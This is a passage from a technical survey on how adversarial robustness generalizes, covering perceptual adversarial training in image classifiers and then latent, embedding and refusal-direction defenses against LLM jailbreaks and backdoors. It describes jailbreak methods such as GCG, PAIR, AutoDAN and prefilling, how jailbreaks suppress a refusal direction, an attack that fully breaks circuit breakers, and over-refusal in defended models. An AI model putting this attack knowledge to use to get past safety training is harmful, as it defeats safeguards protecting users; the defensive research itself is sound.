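The margin $M$ is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right class, so it is positive when the classifier is wrong. The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows in proportion to the distance beyond it, at a rate set by $\lambda$.

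The attack adds a little random noise to the image and then follows the gradient of this expression. A small change in pixels can cause a large change in LPIPS distance, so the attack makes a small trial move first and rescales it. If a trial move of length 0.1 changes the LPIPS distance by 0.02, a step of 0.5 in LPIPS needs a length of about 2.5. The steps shrink from $\varepsilon$ to a tenth of $\varepsilon$ during each search. The first search uses $\lambda=0.01$. Whenever a search ends outside the bound, the attack multiplies $\lambda$ by ten for the next. If the image is still outside the bound after five searches, an approximate projection moves it inside.

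A second attack, perceptual PGD (PPGD), keeps the step-and-project structure of ordinary PGD and approximates both parts. It turned out to be much weaker.

Five searches per image would be too slow for training, so PAT uses Fast-LPA, which runs one ten-step search, raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 and skips the projection. It needs about twice as many forward passes as PGD but hardly any more gradient computations. Some of its images fall outside the bound, which would invalidate a test but does no harm in training.

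The overshoot improved robustness on CIFAR-10. A network trained at $\varepsilon=0.5$ had a union accuracy of 21.9% without projection and 5.8% with it. Training without projection at $\varepsilon=0.4$ gave 4.9%. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that projecting makes the effective bound smaller. Most of the drop came from warping attacks, where accuracy fell from 46.4% to 17.9% with the projection and to 10.3% at the smaller bound. So the breadth of PAT's protection depends heavily on the size of the bound, and a defender who has never seen the attacks has no obvious way to choose between 0.4 and 0.5.

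### Which network measures the distance

In externally bounded PAT, a separate network with fixed weights measures the distance. Laidlaw and his co-authors used AlexNet, a small classifier from 2012. In self-bounded PAT, the classifier being trained measures the distance with its own activations, so the set of allowed images changes with every weight update.

With self-bounding, LPIPS avoids a problem that Goodfellow and colleagues encountered in 2014, when networks enlarged their activations until a perturbation of fixed size hardly mattered. If a network doubles all its activations, the first division in LPIPS cancels the change and the distance stays the same.

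Neither version is clearly better. AlexNet-bounded PAT had higher union accuracy on CIFAR-10 (27.8% against 21.9%), while self-bounded PAT had higher union accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet (32.5% against 25.5%). The researchers traced the CIFAR-10 gap to the size of the bounds. The test attacks moved images an average distance of 1.13 as measured by AlexNet, 13% more than its training bound of 1, and 0.88 as measured by a PAT-trained ResNet-50, 76% more than its training bound of 0.5. When the researchers lowered AlexNet's bound to 0.7 to make the comparison fairer, the union accuracy of AlexNet-bounded PAT dropped to 16.7%.

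### Results on attacks left out of training

The researchers tested ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet-100 against five attacks. They matched the sizes of the attacks using a study of how easily people notice the changes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Trained on $L_\infty$ noise | Trained on $L_2$ noise | PAT, self-bounded | PAT, AlexNet-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ noise | 55.7 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 46.8 |
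| $L_2$ noise | 3.7 | 41.0 | 37.7 | 41.0 |
| JPEG | 10.8 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| Warping | 4.6 | 22.8 | 51.3 | 39.0 |
| Recoloring | 37.5 | 31.2 | 45.1 | 40.8 |
| Union of the five | 0.5 | 12.3 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| LPA | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

PAT does not train on any of the five attacks, yet its best union accuracy is more than twice that of $L_2$ training and far above that of $L_\infty$ training. This is the strongest result for the view that training on internal distances generalizes, but two thirds of the images were still misclassified under at least one of the attacks.

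The gain is also narrower than the union row suggests, because it comes entirely from warping, where accuracy more than doubled, and recoloring. Against both kinds of noise and the JPEG attack, $L_2$ training did slightly better than self-bounded PAT. This may be why Kang and colleagues later found PAT only about a point ahead of $L_2$ training on ImageNet-UA. Only two of their eight attacks warp the image or shift its colors, and several overlay visible patterns, which PAT was never meant to defend against.

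The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern. Over four attacks (the same list without JPEG), PAT's best union accuracy was 27.8%, and no classifier trained on a single $L_p$ norm exceeded 4.6%. But the two PAT networks had only 30.2% and 28.7% accuracy against $L_\infty$ noise, compared with 49.0% for $L_\infty$ training. Against $L_2$ noise they had about 34%, compared with 47.8% for $L_2$ training. PAT is therefore a poor choice for a defender who knows that the attacker will use small pixel noise, particularly as it also tends to lower accuracy on unmodified images.

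PAT reached 64.5% accuracy against warping, compared with 53.9% for a network trained on warping itself. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that the warping in training had been too mild. When they doubled its size, the warping-trained network reached 76.1% against warping, but its union accuracy was still only 0.2%.

The paper overstates PAT's gain in mean accuracy against unseen attacks on CIFAR-10. It reports an increase from about 26% to 49%, but the real gain is about 15 points because the baseline means were miscalculated. The figure given for $L_2$ training is 25.3%, but that network's accuracies against the three attacks it hadn't trained on were 39.5%, 7.8% and 53.5%, which average 33.6%. Dividing their sum by four, the number of attacks in the whole test, gives roughly the published figure. The other single-attack baselines contain the same error. PAT's own mean of 48.5% is correct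 because it trained on none of the four attacks. The union accuracies don't depend on this calculation.

PAT also helped slightly against random corruptions such as blur and snow. On ImageNet-100, using a scale where AlexNet's extra errors under corruption equal 1, the PAT networks scored 0.37 and 0.39, and networks trained on $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ noise scored 0.41 and 0.42.

### Failure inside the trained bound

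The most damaging result for PAT is in the last row of the table, where LPA left the best classifier with 2.4% accuracy. LPA solves the same kind of problem as the attack used in PAT's training but searches more thoroughly, so this isn't a failure to generalize to an unfamiliar kind of attack.

*Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond $\ell_p$ Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) later confirmed the weakness by attacking the AlexNet-bounded ImageNet-100 classifier with a general-purpose solver that can handle any distance with usable gradients. At an LPIPS bound of 0.5, the same bound used in the classifier's training, the solver fooled the classifier on 100% of the images, compared with 97.0% for LPA and 38.5% for PPGD. A developer who had tested with PPGD alone would have thought that most images were safe. Fast-LPA, the attack used in training, exceeded the bound on 42% or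 74% of the images, depending on the loss function.

The results against ordinary noise held up much better. When Liang and colleagues combined their solver with a strong existing attack, the classifier kept 40.9% accuracy against $L_2$ noise and 45.2% against $L_\infty$ noise, close to the 41.0% and 46.8% reported in the original paper.

These results are consistent with each other if each of the five attacks covers only a small part of the changes that the LPIPS bound allows. PAT makes a classifier harder to fool by warping alone or recoloring alone, but an attacker who can combine every kind of change within the same bound still succeeds almost every time. The min-max objective was meant to protect against that attacker too, but training fell far short of that goal.

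Robustness also depends on which network's activations are used to limit the attack. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked a PAT-trained ResNet-50 with LPA, and it kept at least 39.6% accuracy when they measured distance with the classifier itself. When they used AlexNet instead, accuracy fell to 2.4%. They set AlexNet's bound twice as high (0.5 against 0.25) because its distances tend to be about twice as large, so the higher bound doesn't explain the drop. The two networks evidently differ in which images they place close together, and the attack finds images where they differ.

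*R-LPIPS* (2023) reports a similar result with a third measure, an adversarially trained version of LPIPS. On CIFAR-10, PAT held up relatively well against attacks bounded by ordinary LPIPS but was highly vulnerable to attacks bounded by the adversarially trained version. The two measures may not share a scale, so a looser limit may account for part of this drop.

### PAT against later defenses

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) made the widest comparison, in *MultiRobustBench*. They tested 16 published CIFAR-10 defenses against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. As with UAR, a score of 100 means that the defense matched a network, here a ResNet-18, trained on that specific attack. They ranked the defenses by average score and, separately, by lowest score.

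PAT ranked sixth by average score and second by worst-case score. Its worst-case score was 3.04, which means that against at least one attack it had about 3% of the accuracy of a network trained against that attack. All 16 defenses did worse than random guessing in the worst case. PAT had a small advantage in this comparison because LPIPS-bounded attacks were among the nine types.

A modified PAT from an earlier paper by Dai and colleagues ranked first in the worst case, with a score of 3.30. Besides training on the worst image, their method can search for two altered versions of a photograph, both within the LPIPS bound, that the network represents as differently as possible, and penalize the difference. A network trained on three $L_p$ norms at once with extra data ranked first on average, with 67.76. The runner-up, with 65.44, was trained only on $L_2$ noise, with a million additional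 synthetic images. On average protection, training on pixel noise with more data therefore beat training on an internal distance.

Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest to withstand. PAT had the best score of any defense against one of them, the same warping attack that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, but that score was only 50.35. As Dai and colleagues trained PAT for longer, its average score rose but its worst-case score fell. The only attack for which the worst-case score fell was the benchmark's other warping attack, the elastic one from the 2019 studies. The $L_\infty$ networks in ImageNet-UA had similarly gained on the training attack while losing on the others, so using an internal distance evidently doesn't prevent this effect.

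PAT generally scored higher with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 than with the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which the researchers take as a sign that large networks overfit to the attacks used in training. Adding a million synthetic images raised PAT's average score to 69.14 but barely changed its worst-case score. That average comes from a test with weaker $L_p$ attacks than the main ranking used, so it doesn't show that PAT would have ranked first.

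### Training on images from a generator

*Position* (2024), a review of work on multiple and unforeseen attacks, suggests that a generative model could learn the space of attacks and replace the perceptual distance. Two earlier methods made training images with StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. Changing the code slightly gives a slightly different picture that still looks natural. Both methods search for the change that most increases the classifier's error, then train the classifier on the resulting image.

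*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) uses codes whose parts control different features of the picture, so the search can produce fine, medium and large-scale changes. Most earlier methods altered only low-level features, and the added variety is meant to make the defense work against many attacks.

The weakness of this approach is that a generator of natural pictures doesn't produce pixel noise. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that training only on changes to the latent code made classifiers more accurate on normal images and more robust to attacks made with the generator, but $L_p$ attacks still broke them. When the training also included pixel noise, the classifiers were about as robust to $L_p$ attacks as ordinary adversarial training makes them, and did better against new attacks that shifted the colors of the whole image or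 applied filters. Protection from pixel noise apparently still requires training on it. The failure against $L_p$ attacks is evidence that robustness is limited to the attacks used in training, while the improvement against new attacks is evidence that it can generalize.

### Making attacked and clean features look alike

*Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach, bringing the network's features for attacked and unmodified images closer together. The features are the activations just before the last layer, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict from them whether an image has been attacked. Each batch updates the classifier to label ordinary images correctly, then the discriminator to detect attacked images, and then the classifier's early layers to make the discriminator fail.

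The justification is a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how a classifier trained on one kind of data performs on another:

$$e_{\text{adv}}\le e_{\text{clean}}+\tfrac12\,D+c$$

Here $e_{\text{adv}}$ and $e_{\text{clean}}$ are the error rates on attacked and unmodified images, $D$ measures how well the best possible discriminator could separate their features, and $c$ is a constant. If no discriminator can tell the features apart, the error rates have to be close. But $D$ is specific to each attack, and a new attack can have a larger $D$. Bashivan et al. checked this by using a discriminator trained on $L_\infty$ noise to estimate $D$ for other attacks. The estimates predicted well how much each attack would reduce accuracy.

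On CIFAR-10, after training on $L_\infty$ noise, their best network kept 59.4% accuracy against PGD, compared with 40.1% for their own run of ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the stronger test by Croce and Hein, the advantage nearly disappeared, with accuracies of 37.3% and 36.1%. The gains against unseen attacks also shrank under AutoAttack. In PGD tests, accuracy averaged over a range of attack sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.20 to 0.54 against $L_2$ noise and from 0.44 to 0.66 against $L_1$ noise. Under AutoAttack, it rose only from 0.22 to 0.24. None of the nine attacks warped or recolored the image.

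In a side experiment on handwritten digits that bears more directly on internal distances, Bashivan and colleagues dropped the discriminator and instead penalized the distance between the features of an image and those of its attacked version. Although this distance was small on the training attack, the network reached about 80% accuracy under attack and generalized weakly to stronger and unseen attacks. The version with the discriminator reached 97.7% against PGD.

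### Training without attacked images

Jin and Rinard's manifold regularization (2020) trains a network without showing it any attacked images. It penalizes changes in which of the network's internal units switch on when the input changes slightly. In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, its union accuracy was 21.2%, close to self-bounded PAT's 21.9%, but its accuracy on unmodified images was much lower. It also came third in the worst-case ranking of *MultiRobustBench*, just behind the two LPIPS-based methods. Keeping internal activations stable may therefore matter more than the particular attack used in training.

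Layerwise adversarial training perturbs the activations directly, as LAT later did in language models. *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, 2017) describes a version that saves the gradient reaching each chosen layer during one batch of images, then adds a small multiple of that gradient's sign to the layer's activations during the next batch. Because the saved gradients mostly come from images of other classes, the perturbation tends to push each image's features toward a wrong class. Reusing old gradients means the method adds almost no computation.

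Adding these borrowed perturbations at every layer of a network that had no adversarial training cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7%. A one-step attack on the pixels, at the same nominal size, cut it to 41.6%. Adding the borrowed perturbations at the input alone had almost no effect.

Training on them mainly improved accuracy on unmodified images, which rose from 89.4% to 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.1% to 59.2% on ImageNet. It also improved robustness, although the network had never trained on altered pixels. The table compares CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, under one-step pixel noise, where a size of 0 means unmodified images.

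| Training | Size 0 | Size 0.02 | Size 0.06 | Size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 67.5 | 41.2 | 34.7 |
| One-step pixel noise | 88.7 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 77.1 |
| Layerwise perturbations | 91.2 | 88.0 | 79.1 | 68.4 |

Layerwise training gave most of the protection that training on the pixel attack itself gave, and slightly more at the smallest noise size, but it fell behind as the noise grew. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa attribute the difference to how strongly each method suppresses the network's response to its input. Training on pixel noise suppresses the response in every direction, while layerwise training has little effect on the directions that help to classify ordinary images. A one-step attack is far weaker than PGD, so the 68.4% probably overstates how well the network would withstand a stronger attack.

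## The same view in language models: perturbing activations and embeddings

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's layerwise training made a classifier more robust to pixel noise, although it had never trained on altered pixels. Seven years later, Casper and colleagues used the same idea to try to protect models against failures their developers don't know about. Their paper is the most direct link between the vision results and the language model defenses, because they tested one method on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model.

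### Searching for failures in the activations

With $f$ again standing for a network's early layers and $g$ for its later ones, latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Each training example $x_i$ gets its own change $\delta_i$ to the activations. Casper and colleagues clip every changed activation to the range found in the current batch to keep the search near values the network actually produces.

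Researchers who train models against perturbed activations expect this to cover undiscovered failures, because a prompt can affect a model's answer only by changing its activations. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only when the prompt contains a phrase that nobody has thought to try. Testers who search over prompts have to guess the phrase, but a search over activations can produce the same change in the activations without it. If the model learns to answer safely despite that change, the phrase should stop working too.

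Casper and colleagues expect the search to be easier inside the network, because the layers gradually make the input more compressed and abstract. The argument also holds only if the perturbation bound includes the states that real attacks produce, which nobody can check for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

### One method on images and on text

In each experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on data containing eight backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. They then fine-tuned it again on clean data without the triggers, using ordinary adversarial training, LAT or random perturbations of the activations. Because the second round left out the triggers, the backdoors represented failures that the developers hadn't found.

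The image classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Ordinary adversarial training perturbed the input pixels, while LAT perturbed the activations after the last block of convolutional layers. The test used 18 attacks from the benchmark by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues and left out the two that add norm-bounded noise.

All these methods can trade accuracy on normal images for robustness. The researchers therefore trained at many perturbation sizes, saved the network several times during each run, and plotted each saved version's accuracy on normal and attacked images. They summarized the best trade-offs by the area under the curve they form. LAT's gain in this area was 68% greater than pixel training's, and every network on the best curve came from LAT. Pixel training left most networks more vulnerable to the 18 attacks than before. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues had found that pixel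 training helps, but Casper and colleagues see no conflict, since some of their own pixel-trained networks also became more robust.

The text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, had to recognize passages in which someone gets injured. LAT perturbed the third of its 24 hidden layers. The attacks were passages people had written to fool this kind of classifier. LAT's gain in area was only 1.1% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training, and LAT did better only where the trade-off between normal and robust performance was fairly balanced.

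The two percentages aren't comparable, so they don't show that LAT works much better on images. Tokens are discrete, so the ordinary adversarial training in the text experiment perturbed the embeddings, which are already an internal representation. That experiment therefore compared perturbing one internal layer with perturbing another slightly deeper in the network, while the image experiment compared an internal layer with pixels. The image score was accuracy, while the text score was the area under the ROC curve, roughly the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The image attacks were algorithms that searched for errors, while the text attacks were a fixed collection written by people. The text result does show that moving the perturbation a few layers deeper made little difference.

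The chat model, Llama-2-7B-chat, gave mixed results. Casper and colleagues trained it on equal amounts of desirable and undesirable text, then fine-tuned it on desirable text alone and measured how well it forgot the undesirable text. LAT made it forget better than embedding perturbations did on one dataset, and the methods were about equal on the other. LAT also removed backdoors better on one dataset, but embedding perturbations removed the same eight backdoors better on the other.

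In some settings, all three methods made the backdoored model more likely to produce the planted text than before. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a backdoor with an unknown trigger is just the kind of failure LAT is supposed to address. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to set the size of the perturbation.

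They did not test jailbreaks. Three other groups did in 2024, each perturbing the model in a different way, and a fourth reshaped the activations without using any attack.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method by Xhonneux and colleagues, changes the embedding of every token in a harmful request. If the request has $n$ tokens with embeddings $E(v_1),\dots,E(v_n)$, the model instead receives $E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n$. Each $\delta_i$ has its own limit, set at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The attack takes ten gradient steps toward making a particular harmful answer $\hat y$ more likely. Training then minimizes

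$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an answer. The first term makes the refusal $y$ more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term trains on ordinary requests $x_u$ with helpful answers $y_u$, because a model trained only to refuse can end up refusing everything. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary requests and instead limits how far the model's preferences between answers can move from those of the original.

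The researchers tested whether this would protect a model against three kinds of jailbreaks written in actual text. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix. AutoDAN evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly in response to the target's answers. None of these attacks appeared in training, and all of them change the text far more visibly than a small shift in each embedding does.

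Average robustness rose for every model. PAIR succeeded against Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, 10% of the time after CAT training and 40% of the time after training with R2D2, an earlier defense that trains on GCG suffixes. R2D2 also needs about 128 times as many passes through the network as CAT to compute one attack. Phi-3-Mini, a smaller model, resisted every attack after CAPO training. But PAIR still succeeded often against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B after CAT training. Each test also used only 40 harmful requests.

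When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma in the same way but without perturbations, it gained no robustness, so the training data alone can't explain the improvement. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models.

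They found a failure that involved no attack. When they chatted with R2D2 and their own models, the models tended to refuse commands but answer the same requests phrased as "Could you please", whether or not the requests were harmful. The harmful requests in the training data were nearly all commands, such as "Tell me how to", and the embedding perturbations evidently hadn't made up for this narrow phrasing.

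*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain theoretically why perturbing embeddings should help against altered text. It analyzes a much simplified attention model that learns a task from $N$ examples in its prompt. The training attack perturbs the examples' embeddings, while the test attack alters the last $M$ examples themselves, as a suffix attack does. The theory addresses suffix attacks and is hard to extend to role-play or translation.

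More recent tests of CAT include human-written jailbreaks. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) reran CAT on Zephyr and measured the ASR on 40 requests. The ASR fell from 87.5% to 2.5% for human-written jailbreaks, from 95% to 2.5% for AutoDAN and from 77.5% to 22.5% for GCG. Jailbreak templates that surround the request with paragraphs of text seem to lie outside the trained bound. If they do, the first two results are hard to reconcile with the view that robustness is limited to the training attacks. Surprisingly, GCG's optimized suffix, which most resembles the training attack, was the most successful of the three after CAT.

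Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce what was left by changing how CAT combines its losses. Ordinary CAT takes their average, so a few requests on which the attack still works have little influence. The new method, WARDEN, replaces the average with

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on request $i$ and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method concentrates on the worst cases. If three requests have losses of 1, 1 and 3 and $\tau$ is 1, the third gets about 79% of the weight instead of a third.

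On Mistral-7B, this lowered CAT's average ASR across plain harmful requests and the three attacks from 10.0% to 5.6%, and a version for CAPO lowered CAPO's average from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Zephyr, the researchers also applied it to MixAT, which trains on rephrased requests as well as embedding perturbations, and the average fell from 1.25% to zero. Part of the remaining vulnerability therefore came from how CAT weighted its training examples. A low ASR can still be misleading. One WARDEN version of Llama-3-8B also reached zero but scored only 65% on a test of 40 harmless requests.

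### Steering the model toward a harmful answer

In Casper and colleagues' version of LAT, the attack pushes the model away from a good answer without specifying a bad one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a target. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$, and the attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

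$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big)$$

Training teaches the model to refuse despite the perturbation, which applies only to the request's tokens because the refusal and the harmful answer are different texts. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by perturbing several layers than just one, and settled on four, spaced evenly through the network.

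*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the settings of one such training run. The program feeds the model a harmful request and adds perturbations to the embeddings and to layers 8, 16 and 24, with an $L_2$ limit of 6.0. Over 16 PGD steps, the program adjusts these perturbations to make the refusal less likely and the harmful answer more likely. It then holds them fixed and takes four gradient steps on the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The run lasts 500 steps.

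Sheshadri and colleagues combined targeted LAT with embedding perturbations and compared this with plain refusal training, which uses the same kind of examples but no perturbations. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is an older suffix optimizer, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.

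| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The perturbed model did at least as well as the others in every row, and its training used none of these attacks. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Against every attack except PAIR, plain refusal training already achieved most of the reduction in attack success, and the perturbations added only the last few points. The researchers added the hidden-layer and embedding perturbations together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

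The true success rates may be even lower. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the automated judge by hand and estimated that, for some attacks, most of the answers it counted as successes were false alarms. However, they also jailbroke the Llama-3 model with prompts they wrote themselves.

Casper and colleagues hoped to use LAT to fix failures that nobody had identified, but targeted LAT requires the developer to name the failure and supply examples of it. Only the prompt that triggers it can remain unknown. The target seems to have been necessary for defending against jailbreaks. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried perturbations without one, the results were similar against some attacks and much worse against others. Adding a target also helped them remove backdoors more effectively without knowing the trigger, although they needed a rough idea of the bad behavior.

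Some recent work tries to recover the broader promise of protection against unforeseen attacks. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) drops the fixed harmful answer so that the perturbations can produce a wider range of bad behavior during training. It reports substantially better robustness to jailbreaks without excessive refusal of borderline requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses no harmful requests. Its perturbations push the model to agree with undesirable statements from a personality questionnaire, and training teaches it to keep disagreeing. The aim is a trait that lasts longer than one learned from altered inputs.

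### A direction that several jailbreaks share

All of these methods would make more sense if different jailbreaks did similar things inside the network. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, checked this directly. They built on earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find it, Yu and colleagues ran 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests through a model, recorded the activations at the last token of each request, and subtracted one average from the other:

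$$r=\operatorname{mean}\big(h(x):x\text{ harmful}\big)-\operatorname{mean}\big(h(x):x\text{ harmless}\big)$$

They then took requests that had successfully jailbroken the models using GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN or human-written templates, and measured the average shift in activations each attack caused. In three models, all four attacks shifted activations roughly opposite to $r$, with alignment far above chance, so that harmful requests looked more like harmless ones. When they restored the component along $r$ to its usual value for harmful requests, leaving the jailbreak prompt in place, nearly all of the attacks stopped working. This second experiment is more important because it shows that the shift causes the jailbreak.

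This is the best evidence that quite different attacks look alike inside a language model. The vision results have no close counterpart, since even networks trained on a perceptual distance remained vulnerable to attacks within their own bound.

Their defense, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction $r$ from the model's activations during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, ReFAT replaces the activations $h$ with $h-\hat r\hat r^\top h$. For example, $h=(3,4)$ and $\hat r=(1,0)$ give $(0,4)$. ReFAT does this for a random share of the harmful requests and recomputes $r$ every four training steps, because the direction shifts as the weights change. Since it doesn't search for a perturbation, ReFAT takes about a tenth of the computation of CAT or LAT.

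On Mistral-7B, plain refusal training left attack success rates of 57.5% for GCG and 43.4% for PAIR. ReFAT reduced these to 16.6% and 21.8%. Gemma-7B improved by similar amounts against both attacks, but the success rate of human-written jailbreaks was 9.9% with either method.

Yu and colleagues argue that removing this direction approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could make. They compared it with 99 random directions, which is a weak test in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a gradient search might find something much worse. Some attacks still worked on the ReFAT-trained model. One GCG suffix got it to give a harmful answer in Italian, and another got it to give one in slang. The researchers had computed the direction from ordinary English requests, which may explain these failures, and they suggest using a more varied set. Defenses in vision had the same problem on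 a larger scale, working for the kinds of input their designers had in mind and failing on others.

A similar shared direction appears in models that take both images and text. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) estimates the shift that jailbreaks cause in the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and removes it while the model is running. Without the defense, the attacks succeeded 49.8% to 84.9% of the time, depending on the dataset. With the defense, changing which of three jailbreak datasets supplied the direction changed the attack success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. Directions estimated from one category of harm also transferred to four others, with a difference of at most 1.8 points. All the tests in this comparison combined a generated picture with written text, so the results support transfer to new topics and datasets more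 than to new methods of attack.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, made the strongest claim about unseen attacks. They fine-tuned a model so that its internal representations became perpendicular to the original model's on harmful text but stayed close to them on ordinary text. Once the model starts to produce something harmful, its activations no longer support continuing. They call the method "attack-agnostic", reasoning that the representations behind a harmful answer are the same whichever attack led to it. Across nine attacks and plain harmful requests, the average ASR fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. A model with these safeguards also resisted images altered with PGD to produce harmful text, whereas, they noted, standalone image classifiers resist PGD only by losing much of their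 accuracy. Some of the attacks may not have been strictly unforeseen, because the researchers had chosen the method's settings using attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reached a 100% success rate with a modified attack on the embeddings.

### Changing the training attack

The 2024 papers mostly trained a model in one way and tested it on several attacks. The vision researchers had varied the training attack and observed how the results changed, which is more informative. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) did the same for language models in *AttentionSwitch*.

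Their defense leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. It selects 20% of the heads and multiplies each one's output by a factor that depends on the current token:

$$\alpha=\exp\Big[\ln 5\cdot\tanh\Big(\frac{q^\top w}{\sqrt d}+b\Big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a vector of $d$ numbers that the head computes for the token, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. The factor always lies between one fifth and five, so the defense can weaken or strengthen a head's output but can't remove it or change its direction. Training selects the heads and sets the factors together, using 15 harmful requests paired with refusals and 15 harmless ones paired with the original model's answers.

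Obidov and colleagues trained separate versions on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. They tested each version on nine sets of 235 harmful prompts, using five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of prompts rejected, averaged over the models.

| Harmful training examples | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | All nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
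| No defense | 57.2 | 69.5 | 48.9 | 71.2 |
| Plain requests only | 94.4 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 96.4 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| GCG prompts only | 93.7 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 |

A fourth version, trained on a mixture of all three, rejected 96.58% overall, almost the same as the 96.44% for the version trained without jailbreaks. The training attack mattered much more in vision, where Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier trained on $L_2$ noise kept 70.0% accuracy against that noise but only 0.8% against spatial warping. The language models rejected human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts slightly more often when trained on them, but the largest difference between training sets in any column is about six points.

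The version of the defense trained on plain requests still gave helpful answers to 98.5% of ordinary requests, so it did not succeed by refusing everything. The rejection rate can be misleading by itself. After fine-tuning on 30 examples, with the whole model updated, the model rejected 96.1% of the harmful prompts but helped with only 24.6% of the ordinary ones.

Small differences in the table probably mean little, because each version trained on so few examples. DeepSeek-7B, one of the five models, rejected 93.2% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests alone, but 72.8% after training on the mixture, which included five such jailbreaks.

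The comparison with vision is also less direct than it appears from the numbers. Six of the nine test sets, including GCG, come from optimizers that use the model's gradients to choose tokens, and another contains plain requests, so the nine sets cover fewer than nine distinct kinds of attack. The undefended models already rejected 71.2% of the prompts on average, whereas an ordinary ImageNet classifier gets almost nothing right under $L_\infty$ attack. AttentionSwitch trains each model on the kind of refusal it already gives, and may work mainly by strengthening a mechanism created by safety training. Yu and colleagues' refusal direction is a plausible candidate. An image classifier has no comparable refusal behavior to strengthen.

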